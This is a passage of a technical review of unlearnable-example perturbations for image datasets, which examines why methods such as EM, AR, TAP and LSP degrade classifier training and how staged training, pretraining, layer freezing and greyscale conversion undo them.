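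A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns reached 13.54% clean test accuracy, against 94.69% without them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. Generating the patterns took under 3 seconds for either dataset, while EM perturbations took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and more than seven hours for the ImageNet subset. On a face dataset, where the protector altered the photos of 50 people, the trained network recognised those people 13.6% of the time and everyone else more than 80% of the time.

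Other researchers found a somewhat weaker effect on CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.75% accuracy with the same budget, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports 23.92% with a slightly smaller one. Both are far below the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images, so a linearly separable pattern can evidently be enough by itself.

Linear separability is not always enough to make a network take the shortcut. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate number for every pixel instead of using blocks, the classes remained linearly separable, but the trained networks still did well on clean images. Yu and colleagues suggest that the blocks help because neighbouring pixels then vary together, as they do in photographs.

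Random cropping may explain more concretely why some noise failed. On CIFAR-10, the usual crop shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction. A one-pixel shift is enough to misalign pixel-sized noise, but an 8×8 block still covers about half of its old position after an average shift. Fine noise can still work if it is the same throughout a class. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class one fixed pattern of pixel noise, accuracy fell to 10.03%. The noise that failed was both fine-grained and different in every image, so after cropping the network probably had no stable pattern to recognise. This problem doesn't arise for a linear classifier fitted to uncropped perturbations.

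### A texture that a linear classifier cannot sort

Autoregressive perturbations (AR) are a counterexample in the other direction. The protector starts with random values near the edge of the image, then computes each remaining value as a weighted sum of nearby values already filled in. Each class has its own weights. This produces a faint texture that differs from image to image but follows the same rule within a class.

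A strip of four pixels is enough to show what this does to a linear classifier. Suppose that every strip starts with +1 or −1 at random. In class A, each further value is the negative of the previous one, and in class B it repeats the previous one:

| Class | Possible strips | Sum of each value and its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1) | always 0 |
| B | (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1) | always +2 or always −2 |

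The two strips in each class are exact opposites, so any weighted sum that is positive for one is equally negative for the other, and no cut-off puts both A strips on one side and both B strips on the other. A filter that slides along the strip and adds neighbouring values makes the classes easy to separate, because a second layer only has to check whether the result is zero. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 are built from such filters.

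Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the same contrast in real AR perturbations. A linear classifier correctly classified only 39.58% of them, compared with 53.88% of ordinary images, while a two-layer convolutional network can separate them. A ResNet-18 trained on AR images reached only 13.77% clean test accuracy, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to make a dataset unlearnable.

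AR perturbations are nevertheless a true shortcut. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a version of the shuffling experiment that Wu and colleagues ran on OPS. The experiment adds each perturbation to a randomly chosen clean test image. A network trained on AR images predicted the perturbation's label 99.52% of the time, so it hardly used the image itself.

### What separability does predict

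A linear fit to the perturbations alone uses data the trainer never sees, because every published perturbation is already added to an image. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, also fitted linear classifiers to the complete perturbed images. The table combines those fits with the paper's measurements of clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. REM is a variant of EM made with an adversarially trained surrogate, and the two-layer network has no sliding filters. All figures are percentages.

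| Perturbation | Linear fit, perturbations alone | Linear fit, perturbed images | Two-layer network, clean test accuracy | ResNet-18, clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.99 | 56.15 | 94.45 |
| EM | 99.32 | 99.37 | 32.50 | 24.17 |
| NTGA | 99.94 | 95.02 | 39.34 | 23.11 |
| REM | 92.97 | 81.46 | 47.37 | 22.94 |
| Error-maximising | 86.53 | 56.96 | 55.78 | 11.21 |
| AR | 42.09 | 48.13 | 56.75 | 17.41 |

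How well a linear classifier fits the perturbed images is a good predictor of how much they harm the two-layer network. EM images are almost perfectly linearly separable and do a lot of harm, while AR images are no more separable than ordinary images and do none. This relation disappears for ResNet-18, which is harmed most by the error-maximising perturbations, although a linear classifier can hardly use them once they are added to images.

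Zhu and colleagues tested nine methods, which can be ranked by how well a linear model fits the perturbed images and by how much accuracy the network loses. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28 for ResNet-18, and their figures for the two-layer network give 0.72.

AR perturbations also do no measurable harm to a three-layer network without convolutional filters. LeNet-5, a very small network that has such filters, still reached 73.33% after training on AR images, compared with 80.68% on clean ones. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends on both the network and the cue. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose replacing "linearly separable" with "simple", since a two-layer convolutional network can separate AR perturbations. That description fits more of the evidence but is less useful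 for prediction, unless someone specifies in advance which network a perturbation has to be simple for.

Zhu and colleagues also object that training on EM images hurts a linear classifier far less than ResNet-18, though the linear classifier should suffer most if the perturbations are linear shortcuts. Its accuracy on clean images was 39.13% after clean training and 32.09% after training on EM images, a drop of seven points, while ResNet-18 lost 70 points.

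This objection seems weaker in light of the three-weight model. A linear classifier uses a single layer for both the content and the cue, so it immediately starts learning the content it can use. A deep network is slow to start learning content that needs several layers, and the cue removes most of the error before that learning is underway. A deep network can also lose much more accuracy, because most of its accuracy comes from content that a linear classifier cannot use.

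*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* provides some evidence on this timing. It compares the weight updates from perturbed images with those from the same images without perturbations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. After one pass over the data, the similarity was −0.12 for EM and 0.21 for LSP, but 1.00 for both TAP and AR. For AR it stayed above 0.97 through the fourth pass. After ten passes it was within 0.1 of zero for every method tested.

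The network apparently comes to rely on the EM and LSP cues almost immediately, while AR and TAP images at first train it much as ordinary images would. NTGA only partly fits this pattern. Its perturbations are linearly separable, but its similarity was still 0.99 after the first pass and fell to 0.43 after the second.

### Real features with the wrong label

TAP raises a different problem for the shortcut explanation, because its perturbations may be meaningful. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work by adding faint patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify ordinary photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues apply this argument to TAP. On this account, the ship that the surrogate classifies as a frog contains faint but real frog features, and the trainer's network learns to associate them with the label "ship".

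If the protector pushed ships towards "frog" throughout the dataset, the network should tend to call frogs ships, because ordinary pictures of frogs contain frog features. In the three-weight model, this corresponds to a cue that points to the wrong label in ordinary images instead of varying at random, so accuracy would fall towards 0% instead of 50%.

Fowl and colleagues measured an accuracy of 6.25%, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 7.96%. Both results fit this account because they are below the 10% expected from guessing. But Zhu and colleagues measured 11.21%, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports 19.11%, so the effect does not always bring accuracy below chance. Checking which wrong class the network chooses for each image would be a better test, because overall accuracy cannot distinguish a consistent swap of labels from other errors.

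The account also fits the table above. If only a deep network can detect the faint frog features, they should not harm a two-layer network, and the error-maximising perturbations lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The perturbations' linear separability may be a by-product. If the protector pushes all ships towards the same wrong class, their perturbations are likely to resemble one another, which would let a linear classifier sort them by class once the images are removed.

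TAP is still a shortcut by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because the rule works on the training images and fails on ordinary ones. But the rule fails for a different reason than in OPS or LSP. The LSP pattern has no connection with ships outside the altered dataset, whereas the faint frog features in TAP are connected with frogs and the protector has given them the wrong label. A network trained on TAP images may therefore learn something useful about photographs while giving wrong answers.

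REM departs from the simple account in another way. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier can fit its perturbations with 100% accuracy. But in the shuffling experiment of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a network trained on REM images predicted the label of a transplanted perturbation only 17.97% of the time, compared with 88.49% for NTGA. The REM perturbation must affect training, since clean test accuracy collapses, but the network does not treat it as a cue that means the same thing on any picture. Perhaps the network responds to the combination of the perturbation and its original picture, though the experiment does not settle this. The result does show that a deep network may not use perturbations as a linear classifier does, even when they are linearly separable.

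### Does training on these images make a network more linear?

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, from January 2026, turns linear separability into a method, abbreviated PIL. The surrogate is only a linear classifier, which the protector first trains on the ordinary images. It then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ for each image $x$ that minimises

$$0.9\;L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)\;+\;0.1\;L_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

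and publishes $x-\delta$. The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ assigns $\delta$ by itself to the correct class $y$. The other term is small when the classifier finds all classes about equally likely in the published image, so that it can no longer use the picture. The budget is again 8/255.

A ResNet-18 trained on PIL images reached 12.77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 92.11% when trained on clean images. On the ImageNet subset, the figures were 2.26% and 66.00%. Protecting CIFAR-10 with PIL took about 40 seconds, compared with 1,650 seconds for EM on the same kind of test. A protector therefore does not need a deep surrogate, even to fit perturbations to each image.

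But PIL tests more than linear separability. The linear classifier labels $\delta$ a ship, so subtracting $\delta$ removes evidence of a ship from the picture. For that classifier, the published image resembles an error-maximising example, and the trainer's network has to learn that the pattern opposite to "ship" means "ship". LSP isolates separability better because its patterns are unrelated to what the surrogate classifies as a ship.

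The paper's more general claim is that all these perturbations work by making a deep network behave more like a linear one, which would prevent it from learning complicated features. Its main evidence is indirect and comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value of a test image by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. This single step works best when the loss rises in a nearly straight line, so the paper treats a large drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of linearity.

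An FGSM step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.40 points for a network trained with half of its images perturbed by PIL, and by 28.00 points for a network trained only on clean images. Perturbed training data also made the network more vulnerable with each of the seven other methods the paper tested, including EM, TAP, LSP and AR, increasing the drop by 9.60 to 25.44 points at this step size.

A simpler reading of these results is that a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns will be sensitive to faint changes, whether or not it combines pixels linearly. AR supports this reading, because a network needs at least one nonlinear step to use AR perturbations. If FGSM measured linearity, AR's additional drop should have been small, but it was 25.15 points, almost the largest of all and well above PIL's 16.40. FGSM seems to measure reliance on faint cues better than it measures linearity,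 but PIL's success does not depend on the broader claim being true.

### Mutual information between clean and perturbed features

Zhu and colleagues want to replace the linear account with one that also covers AR and TAP. They claim that perturbations work by reducing the mutual information between the features of clean images and those of perturbed ones. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image just before its last layer turns them into a class. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if the two are independent. Zhu and colleagues estimate it using the features from a network trained on an unlearnable dataset.

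Mutual information is hard to estimate when each image has hundreds of features, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimate the mutual information along each, and average the results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 for clean training and 0.675 for random noise, which does almost no harm. For the existing unlearnable datasets, it was between 0.562 and 0.640. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar pattern.

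Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the fall in mutual information and the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.03 for the linear separability of the bare perturbations. The comparison is a little uneven because the 0.78 includes random noise as a tenth method and the 0.03 does not. Without random noise, their numbers give 0.70. Also leaving out the method they designed to reduce mutual information lowers the correlation to 0.57, which could easily be chance with only eight methods. The mutual-information account still does better than linear separability, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

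They also tried to reduce the mutual information directly. Adding a penalty on it to the EM objective lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own method, MI-UE, makes the features of perturbed images from the same class as similar as possible and keeps the classes apart. If all perturbed ships have nearly the same features, those features identify the class but contain very little information about the individual ship, so they share less information with the original picture's features. With MI-UE, accuracy fell to 9.95% on ResNet-18 and 17.82% on the two-layer network, the lowest of the nine methods on both.

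This intervention does not separate the two accounts, because MI-UE perturbations are also almost perfectly linearly separable. A linear classifier correctly classifies 99.89% of the perturbations and 99.91% of the perturbed images. Pulling each class together in the network's features also produced a strong linear cue, so either could explain the low accuracy. A sharper test would use a perturbation that greatly reduces mutual information without containing an easy cue, or one that contains such a cue but leaves mutual information high.

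The theory offers limited support. With $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{pert}}$ for the trained network's expected error on clean and perturbed images, and under some assumptions about how the features are distributed, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; R_{\text{pert}} - 4\,I + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $H(Y)$ the uncertainty about the label, and $d$ a measure of how far apart the two sets of features are. When $I$ falls, the right-hand side rises, but this only raises the ceiling on the error and does not force the error itself to rise. The ceiling is also very high. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless $I$ is above about 2. The estimates are all below 0.72, though averaging over single directions makes them smaller than the full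 mutual information.

The result hardest to reconcile with this account comes from adversarial training, which restored the accuracy of a network trained on EM images to 84.57%, within about half a point of adversarial training on clean images. If reduced mutual information caused the damage, the reduction should have largely disappeared. But it was 0.073 under adversarial training and 0.072 under standard training, each measured against the same type of training on clean images. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise also causes a reduction of 0.052 under adversarial training, so part of the EM figure may be harmless. However, the part of the reduction beyond that caused by random noise fell only from 0.035 under standard training to 0.021 under adversarial training, while the loss of accuracy fell from 70 points to about half a point.

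## When does the network learn the image content anyway?

A network can learn much of what it needs to recognise ordinary photographs and still classify them no better than chance. Its last layer uses features to choose a class. If that layer relies on features that respond to the perturbation, accuracy is low even if the network has also learned features for ships and frogs.

### Retraining only the last layer

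Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for such features by replacing the last layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on each unlearnable dataset for 60 passes and saved a copy of the weights after every pass. For each copy, they froze all the other layers, computed the features of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images, and fitted a new linear layer to predict the correct labels from those features. They then measured each copy's accuracy on the clean test images and reported the highest.

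Part of that accuracy comes from the new layer. A ResNet-18 with random weights everywhere except in the new layer reached 35.97%. Likewise, in the three-weight model, refitting $w$ and $v$ on clean images would bring accuracy back to 90% even if $u$ were still at its starting value of 0.01, so a recovery alone wouldn't prove that $u$ had learned anything.

The network trained on TAP images reached 69.99%, compared with 58.73% for AR and 47.70% for OPS. The most striking result was for class-wise pixel noise, where standard training leaves accuracy at chance but the network reached 66.79% with a new last layer. Networks trained on EM perturbations reached only 39.56% for the sample-wise version and 34.09% for the class-wise version, the latter slightly worse than a network with random weights.

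With TAP and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training while test accuracy stayed low. The TAP result supports the idea that TAP perturbations contain real features with the wrong labels, since the new last layer only has to connect those features to the right labels. With AR and the pixel noise, the features were best after the first few passes and then deteriorated.

The TAP result holds across architectures, with three other networks reaching 64.73% to 71.70%, but the AR result does not. On AR, the convolutional network VGG-16 scored about one point higher than its untrained version, while GoogLeNet, also convolutional, scored eight points lower than its untrained version. A vision transformer gained at least 7.5 points on every unlearnable dataset.

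Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that all the trained networks had a lower loss than the untrained one after this procedure, which they take as evidence that every dataset taught something useful. But a classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would also have a lower loss than the untrained network, at 2.303 compared with 2.379.

The experiment matters for privacy because it shows that a network with low clean test accuracy may still have learned something from the protected images. A company could keep the network and train a new last layer on labeled clean images, but it might not gain anything from the protected ones. Huang and colleagues reached 84.30% with 10,000 clean images alone, so 5,000 might well match the 69.99%, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do not make that comparison. The features they found also help to sort images into ten broad classes, which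 is very different from revealing something about one person's photograph.

### Content that the network learns early and then loses

A network can learn something useful in its first few passes over the data even when the final result is poor. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on REM images. Accuracy on the training images and on clean test images rose together until the third pass, after which training accuracy rose sharply and test accuracy fell.

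Dang and colleagues then tested which layers are responsible. They took the first two of the four blocks of layers from a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, froze them inside a new network, and trained the rest on protected images. In a second network they did the same with the last two blocks. The network with clean early layers did better on ordinary test images. They conclude that early layers pick up the perturbation and pass it on, so that good later layers cannot compensate. The experiment shows that early layers trained on clean images make the protection less effective, but not that a network can learn such layers from protected images.

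Progressive Staged Training is their attempt to do that. The trainer watches for signs that the network has switched to the perturbation, goes back to the weights from before the switch, and slows down learning in the early layers. The warning sign is that images of the same class produce very similar activations in the layer before the last. Dang and colleagues reduce these activations to two dimensions, so that each image becomes a point, and compute

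$$\text{ACM}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{d_{ij}}{r_i m_i+r_j m_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $d_{ij}$ the smallest distance between a point of class $i$ and a point of class $j$. For each class, $m_i$ is the average distance of its points from their centre, and $r_i$ is the largest such distance. Tight, well-separated clusters give a high value. When the value passes a threshold, the trainer multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$ by

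$$\alpha_i = 1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,i/(\beta\tau)-l}}$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ the number of alarms so far, and $\beta$ a setting. With 20 layers and $\beta = 1/5$, the first alarm cuts the learning rate of layers 1 to 3 to less than 1% of its normal value, halves that of layer 4, and leaves the later layers almost unchanged. A second alarm moves the halfway point to layer 8. For CIFAR-10, Dang and colleagues used $\beta = 1/2$, so the first alarm practically stops learning in the first half of the network.

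The table compares their results for ResNet-18 with the last-layer results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. All figures are percentages of clean test images.

| Training images | Standard training | Staged training | New last layer, fitted to clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.41 | 82.43 | – |
| Error-maximising | 6.82 | 82.48 | 69.99 |
| AR | 18.43 | 82.11 | 58.73 |
| REM | 21.86 | 82.11 | 41.02 |
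| EM | 19.93 | 58.63 | 39.56 |
| OPS | 21.71 | 53.25 | 47.70 |
| LSP | 13.67 | 42.73 | 43.31 |

Staged training on error-maximising, AR and REM images gave almost the same accuracy as training on unaltered images. It worked much less well on EM, OPS and LSP images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* offers measurements consistent with this for EM and LSP, where the network relied on the shortcuts almost from the first pass. Going back to an earlier state helps little if the network has hardly learned any content by then. The REM result is harder to explain, since tests with a new last layer showed few useful features at any point in training.

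Staged training lowers accuracy on clean data. ResNet-18 lost ten points, and the average across six architectures fell from 93.20% to 78.55%. The warning signal probably triggers on clean data too, because any network that classifies well groups its classes. Results also vary with the architecture, and one wide network reached only 37.43% on EM images. The early learning doesn't last by itself either. When Dang and colleagues switched back to standard training partway through, the network went back to relying on the perturbation.

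A fuller version adds random greyscale and colour changes, then fine-tunes all the layers. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 87.05% on EM images and 79.69% on LSP images. These results are weaker evidence about when the network learns the image content, because the colour changes alone raised accuracy on EM images to 60.03%.

### Mixing protected and clean images

High accuracy on a mixture of protected and clean images is easy to misread. Dang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on it in the standard way. Its accuracy was 83.90% with EM, 84.65% with REM and 85.19% with LSP, compared with at most about 22% for the same methods when every image was protected.

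As with the mixtures of Huang and colleagues, the fair comparison is with a network trained on the clean part alone. Dang and colleagues do not report that figure, but all three results are within one percentage point of the 84.30% from the earlier experiment, though the training differed. The 40,000 protected images may therefore have contributed almost nothing.

Once a network trained on a mix of protected and clean images has learned the perturbation, its loss on the protected images is close to zero, so their gradients hardly change the weights. The clean images have no perturbation, so the network can lower its loss on them only by learning their content. From then on, it trains much as it would on the clean images alone.

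The comparison is less useful when few images are protected. With 20% of the images protected by EM, accuracy was 93.12%, slightly above the 92.41% for a fully clean dataset. But the 40,000 clean images are probably enough on their own to get close to 92.41%, so we can't infer much from this result about what the network learned from the 10,000 protected ones.

The number of weight updates also matters. One pass over 10,000 images contains a fifth as many updates as one pass over 50,000. If both networks train for the same number of passes, the one with only clean images gets fewer updates, so the protected images can seem more useful than they are.

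The missing baseline is a bigger problem for CIFAR-100. When EM protected 80% of the dataset, Dang and colleagues measured 56.38% accuracy, compared with 70.77% on clean data. That mixture has only 100 clean images per class, and the protected images may have helped.

The same comparison can also show that a network did learn from protected images. When EM protected 80% of CIFAR-10, staged training with the colour changes and final fine-tuning reached 92.86% accuracy, far more than the remaining 10,000 clean images alone are likely to provide. Without those additions, it reached only 72.54%, so the trainer would probably have done better to discard the protected images.

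The OPS results in this experiment are unreliable. Accuracy rises from 82.45% with 20% of the images protected to 92.02% with 80% protected, then drops to 21.71% with all of them protected. The results for the partly protected datasets may be in reverse order.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Many trainers start from a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, rather than from random weights, and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. *When Priors Backfire* tests whether protection survives fine-tuning. The researchers gave ImageNet-trained networks a new last layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned all the weights on protected images. The table gives clean test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

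| Perturbation | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 86.48 |
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 | 57.54 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 85.06 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 | 65.00 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 85.68 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 71.42 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 14.82 |

TUE is designed to also work when the trainer uses no labels. GUE treats the protector and the trainer as players in a game, and BAIT is the paper's own method. Of the older methods, TUE had the strongest effect on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but it had almost none on a pretrained one. GUE protected the images fairly well against one pretrained network and poorly against the other. On CIFAR-100, EM gave almost no protection, since the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.53% accuracy with it and 55.73% without it.

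The pretrained network's new last layer starts out random, so the network would be guessing before fine-tuning. To reach this accuracy, it must have learned which features belong to which class from the protected images, the only CIFAR-10 images available here. In the mixtures, the network can learn this from the clean images alone.

How much pretraining helps depends on what the network learned before. With EM perturbations on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58% accuracy, but one pretrained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, reached only 28.33%, presumably because features learned from digits are of little use for recognising objects such as frogs. The accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on protected images also fell as the researchers replaced more of its layers with random ones.

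The three-weight model suggests that pretraining delays the shortcut without removing it. Suppose that earlier training has raised the content weight $uv$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, the best value when the content is the only cue and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The cue weight $w$ starts at zero. The average error is then 0.18 instead of 0.5, so $w$ grows more slowly than it would from scratch. As $w$ grows, the network relies more on the pixel and the content weight falls. Accuracy on ordinary images stays at 90% until the two weights meet at about 1.55, then drops to 50% because the pixel, rather than the content, now determines the predicted class. This happens after a little over half as much training as $w$ needed to reach 3 from scratch.

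If real networks behave similarly, the protection will depend on how long and at what learning rate the trainer fine-tunes. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, while 0.1 is common when training from scratch. In the paper's learning curve for EM, training and test accuracy rise together, as they do in the model before the switch. Fine-tuning for longer or at a higher rate would test whether a switch follows.

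A protector could compute the perturbations on a pretrained surrogate, but this alone does not solve the problem. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84% for EM and from 74.46% to 56.08% for REM. BAIT changes the objective as well:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)\big]$$

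Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, and $\delta^j$ is the perturbation for a different class $j$. The pretrained surrogate $f_\theta$ learns from correctly labelled protected images, as the trainer's network would. The protector then adjusts the perturbations until the surrogate classifies, for example, a frog image with the ship perturbation as "ship". The protector is therefore optimising for what the shuffling experiment measured. The perturbation has to outweigh the image content even in a network that already recognises that content well.

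BAIT held the accuracy of every pretrained network in the paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison to about 22% or less. In that comparison, the protector computed the perturbations on the same pretrained network that the trainer used. The perturbations also worked on networks with different pretraining, holding accuracy to 20.58% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 9.75% after pretraining on SVHN. But BAIT uses one perturbation per class, so it has the weakness to leaked original images that Yu and colleagues describe.

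### Freezing the early layers

Trainers often freeze part of a pretrained network. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 images. On AR images, accuracy was 12.41% with the last two blocks frozen and 79.27% with the first two frozen, compared with 90.54% on clean images. Freezing the first two blocks instead of the last two also raised accuracy on EM images (from 43.15% to 64.93%) and REM images (from 24.83% to 45.76%), though by less. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most.

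The paper's comparison figures without frozen layers are very low (18.47% for EM), but they appear to come from training with random initial weights. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the pretrained weights and how much from freezing them.

Wang and colleagues propose that the result occurs because pretrained early layers filter out much of the perturbation. They measured how much a perturbation changes the output of each layer, relative to the output for the clean image. In a network trained from scratch on protected images, the change grew from layer to layer. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, it was small at the first layer and stayed small. They attribute this difference to spatial frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in broad, gradual changes of brightness, and early layers trained on such images respond mainly to those.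 The perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail, which the frozen layers respond to only weakly.

If this is right, coarse perturbations should remain more effective on pretrained networks. In *When Priors Backfire*, the pretrained ResNet-18 did reach a lower accuracy with LSP, which uses 8×8 blocks, than with EM, REM or TUE. This is only weak support, because the methods differ in many other ways and training could change every layer of the network.

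Wang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a surrogate with the trainer's exact pretrained weights. These perturbations reduced accuracy to about 28%, but accuracy was 45% or higher when the trainer's weights came from a different pretraining run. A protector usually cannot know which weights the trainer will download.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, is meant to get the perturbation through the filter instead of fitting it to one set of weights. While the surrogate trains on protected images, a penalty keeps its early-layer responses close to those of a fixed reference network given the clean originals. The penalty compares which channels (the outputs of individual convolutional filters) tend to be active together, a common way to describe texture. The perturbation should then pass through the early layers as natural texture and mislead the later ones.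 Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when networks were trained from scratch, fine-tuned with frozen early layers, or fine-tuned after a special pretraining that strengthens the filter.

### Other tasks, and a measure of unlearnability

A protector doesn't know whether the trainer wants a classifier. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained one network to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and divide images into regions together, using Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for many tasks. Perturbations including EM, OPS and AR hardly reduced the network's performance on any of these tasks, and the small differences were close to those caused by random noise.

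For depth and segmentation, this is not surprising. A perturbation that indicates "kitchen" does not reveal how far away each point is, so the network still has to use the image content. But scene classification did not fail either. The shared layers may learn content from the other three tasks, which the classifier can then use. Ye and colleagues also computed EM perturbations directly against other tasks and against the sum of all the losses, again with little effect. They suspect that the tasks pull the same weights in different directions, which makes it hard to find a perturbation that satisfies all of them.

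They also argue that test accuracy is a poor measure of unlearnability and propose one based on the weights. For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer, Sharpness-Aware Learnability is the largest change in training loss that a small change $v$ to those weights can cause:

$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|$$

A weight counts as learnable if this value is above a threshold taken from clean training. The Unlearnable Distance is the average number of learnable weights during training on protected images, divided by the average for clean images. A distance near 0 means that learning almost stopped, and a distance of 1 means that it went on as usual.

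For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.157 for OPS, 0.187 for EM, 0.343 for LSP, 0.464 for REM and 1.639 for TAP. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, EM and TAP both reduced accuracy to 1.20%, but their distances were 0.011 and 2.269. Ye and colleagues conclude that TAP images are not truly unlearnable, because the network keeps learning from them but learns the wrong things. The last-layer experiment supports this conclusion about TAP, which left the most useful features. It does not support the rest of the distance ranking, because OPS has the lowest distance of these five methods but left more useful features than EM, LSP or REM.

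A small distance may mean only that training finished quickly. Once a network has learned a very easy cue, its loss is close to zero and small changes to the weights make little difference, whatever else the network has learned.

The comparison across architectures appears to contain a mistake. The distance is defined for clean and protected networks of the same architecture, but the published values for TAP and OPS all match a division by ResNet-18's clean count. Dividing by the vision transformer's own clean count changes its distance from 0.584 to 1.69 for TAP and from 0.818 to 2.36 for OPS. Its distance for EM is 1.573, so by this measure none of the three stopped the transformer from learning. This agrees with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who found useful features in a vision transformer after training on each unlearnable dataset they tested.

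Adversarial training is a more serious problem for the measure. It restores most of the accuracy that EM perturbations take away, but it also lowered the distance for EM images from 0.187 to 0.120, which should mean that the network learned even less from them.

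## How do greyscale and JPEG compression remove a shortcut?

Staged training and pretrained weights change how a network learns from protected images. A trainer can instead change the images themselves, so that little of the cue is left when training starts. Two of the simplest ways are converting the images to greyscale and saving them as low-quality JPEGs.

### Squeezing inputs at test time

The idea comes from research on protecting already trained networks from adversarial examples. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued in *Feature Squeezing* that image formats can represent far more detail than a classifier needs. A pixel with 8 bits for each of its three colour values can be any of about 16 million colours, and most of the differences between them don't matter for telling a frog from a ship. Adversarial examples exploit such differences. Squeezing maps many nearly identical images to one,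 which often removes small changes. Xu and colleagues ran a classifier on each image and on its squeezed copy, and flagged the image as adversarial if the two predictions differed too much.

The two kinds of squeezing tested were bit-depth reduction, which allows fewer values per colour, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 2.27% of adversarial examples correctly without squeezing, 44.82% with 4 bits per colour value, and 77.27% with median smoothing over 2×2 pixels. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.84% to 93.11% with bit-depth reduction and to 89.29% with median smoothing.

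In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) used JPEG compression for the same purpose. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial changes tend to consist of such detail. Because strong compression also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, they retrained the network on compressed ones.

With an unlearnable dataset, the trainer squeezes the training images, by converting them to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs, before the network learns from them. This only has to damage the cue enough that the network does better by learning the image content. Squeezing at test time has to do more, because it must bring each altered image close enough to the original for a fixed network to classify it correctly.

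### Removing colour

*Going Grayscale* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied squeezing to unlearnable datasets after examining sample-wise EM perturbations. Within one image, these perturbations hardly varied from place to place but differed strongly between the red, green and blue channels, so they were more like a tint than a pattern. If the network relied on the tint, removing the colour should undo the protection, and it largely did. Converting the protected CIFAR-10 images to grey raised ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 24.47% to 90.06%, averaged over five runs. Training on grey versions of the unaltered images gave 93.04%.

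Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted sum:

$$\text{grey} = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

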